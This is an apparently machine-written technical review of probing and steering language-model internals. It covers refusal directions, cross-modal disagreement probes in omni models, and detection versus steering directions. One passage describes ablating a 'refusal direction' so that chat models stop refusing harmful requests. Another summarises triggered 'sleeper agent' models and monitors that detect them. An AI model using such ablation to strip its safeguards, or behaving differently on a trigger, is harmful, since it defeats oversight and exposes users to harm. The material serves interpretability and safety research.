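# Internal model representations as runtime monitors and as points of intervention

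## What does it mean to read or change a model's internal state?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the result of the previous layer. The results passed between layers are lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. These numbers come from training rather than design, and most of them mean nothing to a person who looks at them.

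Researchers can read a model's internal state by training a small classifier to tell from the numbers inside the model whether, say, a request is harmful or an answer is made up. This leads to monitors, which score a running model and can raise an alarm or block a reply. Researchers can also change the numbers while the model runs and watch what happens to the output, which leads to ways of correcting a model without retraining it. It would be convenient if one discovery served both purposes, so that finding the sign of a problem also showed how to correct it.

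### From prompt to answer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, called the token's first hidden state, $h_0$.

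Every layer $\ell$ updates the hidden states in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, write them (leaving out some rescaling) as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step moves information between tokens, so the hidden state at "is" can include information from "capital" and "France". The second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately and often supplies stored facts. Each step adds its result to the token's hidden state, so at any layer the hidden state equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. It makes intervention easy, because when a researcher adds a vector at layer 15,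 later layers process it with the rest of the sum.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so if "Paris" scores 9 and "Lyon" scores 6, "Paris" is about twenty times as likely. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A multiple-choice test compares the logits of A, B, C and D.

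An omni model also accepts pictures and sound. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, use the term for models in which a separate encoder handles each kind of input and one shared language backbone does the rest. The backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the three models they tested, is an ordinary transformer with an image encoder and an audio encoder attached, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). In the newer *Qwen3.8-Omni*, the main audio encoder produces about one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, so a three-second spoken question takes up some 19 tokens. An adapter projects these into the same space as the word vectors, and the model lines up text, image and audio tokens in a single sequence. (Its backbone departs from the equations above: some layers carry a fixed-size summary of the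 earlier context in place of full attention.)

From that point on, a slice of sound has a hidden state, just as a word does, and passes through the same layers. Researchers can therefore compare an audio input with an image at the same layer, or try a text-trained classifier on both. However, a given direction in the shared space may not mean the same thing for text, audio and images.

### Probes and steering vectors

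The simplest tool for reading a model's hidden state is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on examples for which they already know the right answer.

In a simplified example, the hidden state has three numbers, and a probe for harmful requests has learned the weights (0.5, 1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5. One prompt produces the state (2, −1, 3), which scores 0.5 × 2 − 1 + 3 = 3, so the probe flags it. Another prompt produces (2, 1, −1), which scores 1, so the probe does not flag it.

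The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a state lies along that direction. Subtracting the average hidden state of many harmless prompts from the average for many harmful ones also gives a direction, and it takes less computation. If the harmful average is (2.5, −1, 2.5) and the harmless average is (1.5, 0, −0.5), the mean difference is (1, −1, 3).

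Steering adds such a vector $v$ to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ and the mean difference as $v$, the harmless state (2, 1, −1) becomes (3, 0, 2), and the later layers carry on from there. The probe would now give it 3.5 and flag it. That proves nothing about behaviour, though. Simple arithmetic ensures that a push roughly along the probe's weights raises the probe's score; the test is whether the model's output changes. A push can also miss the probe altogether. Adding (0, 1, −1) to the same state gives (2, 2, −2), which still scores 1, whatever the later layers make of it.

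Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it. For the direction (0, 0, 1), this sets the third number to zero.

Both tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers every concept, and a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak form covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues include both reading and changing in their definition: projecting a hidden state onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding that direction shifts the model's behaviour to match. The success of probes and steering supports the weak form. Some concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, or can't be captured by a straight line, which is evidence against the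 strong form. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

### Scores and controls

A probe gives a graded score, so somebody has to choose the threshold for a positive result. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 0.5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

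A working monitor needs a threshold, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, matters. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 raises no false alarms but misses one harmful prompt. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three harmful prompts but also flags half of the harmless ones. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so even a false positive rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless requests. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise that many.

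Plain accuracy is also misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If 95 of 100 prompts are harmless, a detector that never flags anything is right 95 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each class, so that detector scores 50 per cent. Cho and Park report balanced accuracy for all their probes.

Interventions need a different test, the random-direction control, which applies a change of the same size at the same layer but in a random direction. Any large enough change to a model's internal state will disturb its output. A steering result without this control is therefore hard to interpret, because the effect may have nothing to do with the concept the vector is named after.

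### Why one direction seemed enough

The assumption being tested is that the same direction can be used both to read a state and to control it. Ordinary practice relies on this assumption. Barez and colleagues, for example, list the weights of a trained probe as one ready source of steering vectors. An early result also seemed to support it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote positive text when they held that neuron at one and negative text when they held it at zero.

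The result that did most to support the assumption concerns refusal, chat models' trained tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and at each token position after the instruction. For each model, they kept the difference vector that performed best on a small validation set.

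Removing that direction from every hidden state mostly stopped the models from refusing a separate set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. In one small model, hidden states aligned strongly with the direction for harmful instructions and much more weakly for harmless ones. Researchers could therefore use the same vector, made from two averages, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and to turn refusal on or off.

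This is good evidence about control, but weaker evidence that the same direction serves for both reading and control. Arditi and colleagues chose each vector for how well it stopped and started refusals, and did not test whether it was the best available detector. The measurements of alignment come from a single model. The data are also confounded. The harmful prompts are the ones the models refuse, so a difference of averages cannot distinguish recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. The team acknowledges that its "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger.

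Later experiments, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated harm from refusal and found families of directions that can mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering with any of them nevertheless leads to the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, so directions that differed when read had much the same effect when used to change the model's behaviour.

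### Two older warnings

Doubts about what a probe shows predate chat models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe succeeds because the hidden states encode the property being tested or because the probe has learned the task itself. They tested probes that label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only memorise the labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

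| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task. However, the neural network could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The ranking of ELMo's layers also depended on the measure. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

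*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method because giving each word a fixed label makes the task unnatural. "Love", for example, must get the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, and a probe that only memorises does best. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses an adapted version, to test whether a probe is relying on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Selectivity, which is the probe's AUROC minus the control probe's, averages 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

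Control tasks test the probe, but they don't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

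| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities (people, places) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Deleting the 585 directions that encode part of speech does great damage to BERT's predictions, although deleting the same number of random directions does nearly half as much. A probe detects phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, yet deleting this information does not harm the predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of removal.

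Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after removing information does not prove that the model was not using it, because the model may hold the same information in a second form or reach the same output by another path. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use information about phrase starts in earlier layers and no longer need it by the point where they intervened. The intervention can also remove related information.

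### Present, used, useful

Whether a hidden state contains some information and whether the model uses it are therefore separate questions that need separate tests. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden state that has two parts, where the later layers use only the second. If the first part holds a perfect record of some fact, a probe will find it there, but changing that record will never affect the output. They add that real hidden states have so many dimensions that some linear map will probably extract a simple fact the model never uses. A good probe with a proper control task can show whether the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the hidden state, see the output change, and compare the effect with that of interventions along random directions.

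A signal can be useful to a monitor even if the model does not use it, as long as it reliably accompanies the behaviour being monitored. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team collected hidden states from a model answering "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two means as a detector. The detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

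MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation was that triggered and untriggered states lie so far apart that many different directions would separate them. This helps a monitor, at least while the gap stays that wide on untested inputs. But most of these directions may have no effect on the behaviour, so pushing the model's state along the detector's direction may not fix it.

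## Can a signal predict a multimodal failure without causing it?

An omni model can answer the same question differently depending on whether the evidence is audio or an image, which researchers call cross-modal inconsistency. It is a good test of the difference between reading a state and controlling it, because detecting a disagreement doesn't require knowing which answer is right. Cho and Park asked whether the part of the hidden state that predicts a disagreement also produces it, and concluded that the two parts are distinct. Their experiment shows a large gap between them. How strongly that gap supports their conclusion depends on how strongly they intervened on each part and on what the predictive signal is.

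### How often do the answers differ?

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, turned written questions into pictures of the same words. They put each question to 15 models as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and counted only the questions whose picture the model could transcribe perfectly. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms to 90.7 per cent of these questions, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 6.6 per cent. Misreading can't explain the inconsistency that remains. Among the open models, consistency was higher where a word and a matching image had more similar hidden states. That is a correlation across models, and van Sprang and colleagues left open whether the similarity causes the consistency.

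*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests audio as well as text and vision, using 10,220 four-option questions, each presented in six arrangements of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, chose the correct written option for 88.6 per cent of questions when the evidence was visual and 71.0 per cent when it was audio. People scored 95.6 and 92.4 per cent.

Cho and Park took their items from two parts of this benchmark, and the two versions of an item do not carry quite the same information in either part. The 1,350 "external knowledge" items pair an album cover with a music clip, a film poster with the sound of a trailer, or a singer's portrait with a song. Both versions have the same answer but give different evidence for it, so a model may recognise a singer's face but not the voice. The 465 spatial items probably all come from one task, putting musical instruments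 in order from left to right, because it is the only one of the three spatial tasks that uses still images and its published percentages fit a total of 465. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni got 81 per cent of this task right from the picture and 21 per cent from stereo sound, where guessing gives 25 per cent. According to *MiDashengLM-Spatial* (2026), which presents a model built for spatial sound, the Qwen audio and omni models typically merge stereo channels, for example by averaging them, which discards the difference between left and right. Many of the spatial disagreements may therefore be between an informed answer from the picture and a guess from the sound.

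### Splitting the hidden state

Cho and Park tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on both sets of items, giving six conditions. They ran each model twice on every item, once with the sound and once with the image, using the same question and four options. The two answers differed on 23 to 70 per cent of items, depending on the condition. For each run they saved the hidden state $h$ at the last position of the prompt, where the logits for A, B, C and D determine the answer.

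The first step locates the answer. At each layer they trained a probe with four sets of weights, one for each letter, to predict the letter that the model chose, whether or not it was correct. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so the four sets of weights contain only three independent directions. These directions span the Answer Subspace. Let $Q$ be a matrix whose three columns span the same subspace, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. Then

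$$r = h - QQ^\top h$$

is the hidden state with the Answer Subspace taken out. $Q^\top h$ gives the state's three coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying by $Q$ turns them back into a vector to subtract.

The second step looks for signs of disagreement in what remains. The disagreement probe gets one example per item, which joins the remainder from the audio run, the remainder from the image run and the difference between them:

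$$x = [\,r_a,\; r_v,\; r_v - r_a\,].$$

It predicts $z$, which is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Its weights form three blocks, each with as many entries as a hidden state. A singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that best summarise a matrix, reduces these blocks to two directions that span the disagreement subspace. Each direction also has as many entries as a hidden state, so we can shift the hidden state of a single run along it.

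The third step is the push, which is steering confined to a chosen subspace:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha B\delta.$$

Here $B$ contains the directions of that subspace and $\delta$ specifies a direction within it. In the Answer Subspace, the push runs from the average state for the model's current letter towards the average for the next letter, for example from A to B or from D to A. In the disagreement subspace, it runs from the average state for agreeing items towards the average for disagreeing ones. As a control, a third push goes in a random direction within a random two-dimensional subspace outside the Answer Subspace. All three pushes act at the same layer, about three quarters of the way through the model. One unit of $\alpha$ is one standard deviation of the states' natural spread within that subspace.

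### What each probe can read

The answer can be decoded from around the middle layers of each model onward. By the final layer, the letter decoded from the Answer Subspace matched the model's answer 94 to nearly 100 per cent of the time, including on items where the two runs disagreed. Decoding also stayed accurate when Cho and Park shuffled the options. Gemma stayed with the same option under its new letter in only 37 per cent of its spatial runs and otherwise chose the old letter or a third one, but the decoded letter matched the letter it chose after the shuffle 97 per cent of the time.

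The disagreement probe is far less accurate. Its balanced accuracy on the remainder was 66 to 73 per cent at the final layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two-dimensional subspace alone gave 64 to 72 per cent, while a disagreement probe confined to the Answer Subspace reached only 50 to 65 per cent. Cho and Park therefore conclude that the predictive information lies mainly outside the Answer Subspace.

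A linear probe can't compare the two answers in the Answer Subspace, even though together they determine whether there is a disagreement. Suppose there were only two letters, with A coded as +1 and B as −1. The agreeing pairs are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), the disagreeing pairs are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and no weighted sum with a threshold separates the two groups. A detector that first decoded both letters and then compared them would be right about nine times in ten or better. The median distance between the two runs in the Answer Subspace was also 1.9 to 5.3 times larger for disagreeing items than for agreeing ones. The subspace therefore contains information about disagreement, and the finding about location holds only for linear probes. Outside the Answer Subspace, the probe probably detects some property of an item that makes disagreement more likely, rather than the disagreement itself.

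One candidate is modality, since each pair contains a sound and a picture. A separate probe distinguished audio states from image states perfectly, but the direction it used was nearly perpendicular to the disagreement subspace. Removing the average difference between audio and image states changed the disagreement probe's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. This second result is unsurprising, because a difference that is the same in every pair can't be used to distinguish between pairs. Modality remains partly readable within the disagreement subspace, so Cho and Park claim only that the subspace isn't aligned with the modality direction.

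The control for answer identity is less convincing. Some letters might go with disagreement more often than others, so the control compared only items on which the audio run had given the same letter. The probe still reached 67 to 73 per cent accuracy, well above its accuracy with shuffled labels. But if the audio answer is always A, the runs disagree exactly when the image answer isn't A, and a linear probe can learn that rule if any trace of the image answer survives in the remainder. Accuracy in fact rose in all six conditions under this control, although only about half the items or fewer remained.

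Some trace of the image answer may well survive. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a property is hidden from all linear probes only if every class has exactly the same average state, and removing one probe's weights doesn't guarantee that. Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions until no new probe worked, a technique that *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) calls iterative nullspace projection. Cho and Park removed three directions in a single round. The remaining trace is probably small, because a clear one would have raised accuracy well above 73 per cent, but a signal outside the Answer Subspace can still carry information about the answer.

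### What the pushes changed

The first three numeric columns show the percentage of predictions that changed under the largest push, 40 standard deviations. The last two cover only items on which the runs agreed before the push, and show the percentage on which they disagreed after an Answer Subspace push of the same strength.

| Model and items | Answer Subspace | Disagreement subspace | Random subspace | One run pushed | Both runs pushed |
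|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, external | 98.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 98.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, spatial | 89.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemma, external | 98.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 95.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemma, spatial | 82.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 76.7 | 25.0 |
| MiniCPM, external | 100.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| MiniCPM, spatial | 99.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 6.7 |

Pushing along the disagreement subspace has about as little effect as pushing at random. In a separate count for Gemma on the spatial items, the random push changed 18 of 100 predictions and the disagreement push changed 6.

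The effect of a push also depends on the layer. At an earlier layer, where a probe could not yet read the answer, the largest answer push changed at most 3 predictions in 100, and the disagreement push changed between 0 and 9. We can't conclude anything about the disagreement subspace in particular from this, because the answer push, which works so well deeper in the model, also had little effect at that layer.

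Most of what the last two columns show about disagreement follows from the first column, because the audio run and the image run are separate. If they agree and a push changes the answer in only one of them, they must then disagree. The result shows that displacing one answer state is enough to produce a disagreement, but it does not show whether natural disagreements begin that way. The result also depends on a strong push. At 5 standard deviations or less, pushing both runs produced more disagreement than pushing one, because the same push changed the answer in one run and not in the other.

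It is also unclear what effect a successful disagreement push would have had. Disagreement is a relation between two runs, and neither run has access to the other. A push in a single run can create a disagreement only by changing that run's answer, and the disagreement direction doesn't favour any particular letter. At most, the push might make the model less sure of its choice. Cho and Park counted changed letters in this test, so they would have missed a loss of confidence that didn't change the letter.

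When a picture and a text contradict each other within one prompt, however, a direction found by reading the model's hidden states can also control its behavior. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes an earlier method, MPS, that uses contrasting examples of such conflicts to find a direction for the modality the model prefers. Adding this direction to the hidden state steers which source the model follows. This is less surprising here because the whole conflict takes place in a single run.

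### Were the pushes really the same size?

The pushes that Cho and Park describe as matched cover the same number of standard deviations, each measured in its own subspace, but differ greatly in length. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the external items, one standard deviation is 7.24 units in the Answer Subspace and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace, so a push of 40 standard deviations is about 290 units long in the first and 34 in the second.

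The appendix includes results for pushes of roughly equal length. In the Answer Subspace, a push of 5 standard deviations, about 36 units long, changed 9 per cent of predictions. The disagreement push of 34 units changed 1.5 per cent. The answer direction still has more effect, but the contrast shrinks from 98 per cent against 1.5 to 9 per cent against 1.5 (roughly 18 predictions against 3).

Both ways of scaling the push are reasonable. Using standard deviations accounts for the range of values that later layers normally receive, while using equal lengths treats every direction alike, as a test of raw sensitivity should. The answer direction has the stronger effect under both, at least in this condition. A good deal of the near-total control in the table is due to the length of the push, and an experiment with equal lengths in all six conditions would show how much.

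Both pushes are also much larger than the typical natural difference between the two runs. When the runs disagree without a push, their answer states are a median of 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations apart. A push of 2 standard deviations changed only 2 to 11 per cent of predictions, and in the Qwen and Gemma conditions even a push of 10 changed half of them or fewer. This comparison is approximate because the distances and the pushes may come from different layers. At the layer of the pushes, disagreeing pairs were on average only 4 to 37 per cent further apart than agreeing pairs. A small displacement at that layer therefore doesn't reproduce the natural failure very well.

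A push can also fade before it reaches the output. In a check on 40 items, Cho and Park found that the disagreement push arrived in full, at 39.97 standard deviations, and that the disagreement probe classified every pushed state as a disagreement. The displacement then fell to 3.88 standard deviations in later layers and to 0.87 after the model's final rescaling. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the trace of an added vector decays exponentially over the following layers. Hidden states also tend to resist small disturbances, which *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls activation plateaus.

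The null result has two possible explanations. Later layers may not use the disagreement direction, or they may move an implausible state back towards a normal one, in which case the direction could still matter in a run without intervention. Cho and Park acknowledge that their measurement doesn't distinguish active correction from ordinary shrinkage. Under either explanation, intervening at that layer doesn't repair the model.

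Deleting each subspace gave a much weaker contrast. Deleting the Answer Subspace significantly changed the margin between the model's top two letters in five of the six conditions. Deleting the disagreement subspace did so in only one, and by about as much as a random deletion. No deletion changed more than 9 of 240 predictions, even though a probe can read the answer almost perfectly from the Answer Subspace's three directions. The Answer Subspace is therefore a good place to push, but it can't be the only part of the model that carries the answer.

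### Is the probe reading difficulty?

Item difficulty could plausibly explain much of the signal. A model's two runs agree when it can answer correctly from the sound alone and from the picture alone, but they disagree three times in four when it picks at random among four options in both. A probe that detected only difficulty would therefore predict disagreement better than chance, but we would not expect pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction to move its answer towards another letter.

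Text models hold information that helps predict their failures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies linear probes to hidden states taken before the model starts answering mathematics problems. The probes' scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard people found the problems, and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) looks for the same signal across the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

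Cho and Park accept that difficulty or ambiguity may account for part of what their probe finds. In four of the six conditions, a moderate answer push changed disagreeing items more often than agreeing ones, which hints that the model was less confident in its answers to the disagreeing items, though the groups were small. A better test would match agreeing and disagreeing items on the model's confidence and see whether the probe still told them apart. If it didn't, the experiment would have found a difficulty signal, which predicts disagreement because hard items produce both the signal and the disagreement.

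### Why it can't yet serve as a monitor

A monitor doesn't need a signal that causes the failure, as the sleeper-agent detector showed, but this signal has other problems. The probe reads hidden states from both runs, so a system would have to receive the same content twice, as sound and as an image, and most users supply only one. As Cho and Park point out, the probe also can't warn of a disagreement before both predictions are available. By then a system can compare the two letters and catch every disagreement, while the probe is right about seven times in ten. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because both runs can give the same wrong answer.

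A useful monitor would use the audio run alone to estimate the chance that a picture would have led to a different answer. This requires training a new probe on one state at a time and testing it on items that come in only one form.

Often, as with video, sound and picture arrive together and the model gives just one answer. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied this case without probes, by swapping the sound and the image between two samples that share a question but have different answers. For questions about the sound, they measured how far each swap shifted the model's preference between the two answers. If $E_A$ is the effect of the audio and $E_V$ the effect of the image, the image's share is

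$$\frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|},$$

which should be zero. It was close to one half in both model families they tested, so the picture influenced answers about the sound roughly as much as the sound did. Training on the swapped samples, with labels that follow the sound, cut the image's share by 59.9 per cent. Because Ma and Lin changed the inputs themselves, their evidence about causes doesn't depend on finding the right direction in a hidden state. But each test needs a second sample with a different answer to the same question, which an evaluator can prepare in advance and a monitor watching live traffic usually can't.

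## Why can the best detecting direction differ from the best steering direction?

Cho and Park's disagreement probe was a hard case for steering because it compared two runs, and steering acts on only one. But the best directions for detection and steering can also differ when the property belongs to a single hidden state, such as whether an answer is true or a review is positive. This is partly because a detector has to separate two groups of states, so it should discount directions in which states from the same group vary widely. That variation doesn't affect how the model responds to a steering vector, which moves one state at a time.

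### From the mean difference to the Fisher discriminant

The mean difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average hidden states of examples with and without some property. A linear probe with weights $w$ scores a state $h$ as $w^\top h$, so the average scores of the two classes differ by $w^\top \Delta\mu$.

How well that gap separates the classes depends on how much the scores scatter around each average. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ records the scatter. It is a matrix with the variance of each number in the hidden state on the diagonal and, everywhere else, a measure of how two of the numbers vary together, all taken around each class's own average. The scores within a class then have variance $w^\top \Sigma_W w$, and a good detector makes the gap large relative to it:

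$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W w}.$$

Without the denominator, the best direction of a given length would be $\Delta\mu$ itself. With it, setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma_W w \propto \Delta\mu$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

This is the Fisher discriminant. It matches the mean difference when each class is spread equally in every direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Otherwise the two directions generally differ.

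Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the mean difference is (2, 1), and the within-class variances are 4 and 0.25, with no covariance. The first number differs more between the classes on average, but it is much noisier. Dividing each component of the mean difference by its variance gives (0.5, 4), which points about 56 degrees away from (2, 1).

With either set of weights, the two classes' average scores differ by 5. Along the mean difference, the scores have a variance of 2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 16.25, so the averages are 1.24 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.81. Along the discriminant, the variance is only 5, so the averages are 2.24 standard deviations apart and the AUROC rises to 0.94.

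Now suppose the model's output depends only on the first number. A push of length one along the mean difference moves that number by 0.89. A push of the same length along the discriminant, which is the better detector, moves it by 0.12, about a seventh as much.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often have fewer examples than that, so the estimated $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. The standard remedy, called regularisation, adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

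$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ keeps the direction close to the discriminant. A very large one swamps the differences in variance and leaves the mean difference. The natural unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 2.125 in the example.

| $\lambda$ | Direction (length one) | AUROC | Movement of the first number |
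|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (0.12, 0.99) | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 0.1τ | (0.21, 0.98) | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| τ | (0.61, 0.79) | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 10τ | (0.86, 0.51) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.81 | 0.89 |

### Why expect the mean difference to steer?

The values in the last column depend on what we assumed about the output. If the output depended on the second number instead, the discriminant would steer better than the mean difference, by 0.99 to 0.45. The covariance explains why a detector should use a direction other than the mean difference, but we can't infer from it which directions later layers respond to.

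The mean difference sometimes fails to steer a model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) links its success to how well a concept aligns with the directions that produce output tokens. For continents, this alignment score peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the target probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the score stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a mean difference separated fake from real entities perfectly, but adding it to the model's states made the model fabricate more. However, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a single decodable direction that also reliably changes which language a model writes in.

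Brain imaging research still offers a good reason to try the mean difference first. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues argued in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) that different goals call for different analyses. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, while a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient needs an accurate reading.

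A later imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, shows how much the best detecting and steering directions can differ. If one measurement equals a quantity $Y$ minus some noise, and a second equals the noise alone, their sum is exactly $Y$. The best predictor therefore gives both a weight of 1, although the second has nothing to do with $Y$. Changing the second measurement would change the prediction but not $Y$.

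Haufe's correction multiplies a predictor's weights by the covariance of the data, which recovers the pattern that the signal leaves in the measurements. For the Fisher discriminant, that pattern is the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying (0.5, 4) by the variances 4 and 0.25 gives (2, 1). So if a model represents a concept by shifting its state from one class average to the other, adding the mean difference reproduces that shift, while the discriminant includes components that help cancel noise.

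### Comparing pushes at the same side effect

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker tested the regularised family on three instruction-tuned models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed 13 directions with $\lambda$ between $0.001\tau$ and $1000\tau$, plus the mean difference, at one layer slightly before the middle of each model. They used half of the data to compute the directions and the other half to test them.

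The truthfulness experiment used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with 5,882 reference answers labelled true or false. It measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment experiment used 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each review was cut off after 24 words and followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the experiment measured how far steering shifted the odds from words like "terrible" towards words like "great".

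Where Cho and Park matched their pushes by standard deviations, Sadeghi and Becker equalised the side effect, the amount by which a push disturbs the model on text unrelated to the concept. They took 200 sentences from Wikipedia and compared the model's next-token probabilities without the push, $p_0$, and with it, $p_T$:

$$K = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{x}\sum_{v} p_0(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(v \mid x)}{p_T(v \mid x)}.$$

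The inner sum, over all tokens $v$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the push changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. To keep a direction from scoring higher just by disturbing the model more, they compared all directions at the same value of $K$. For each model and concept, they set this value to the side effect of a modest push along the mean difference. They then tried each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its steering effect at that value.

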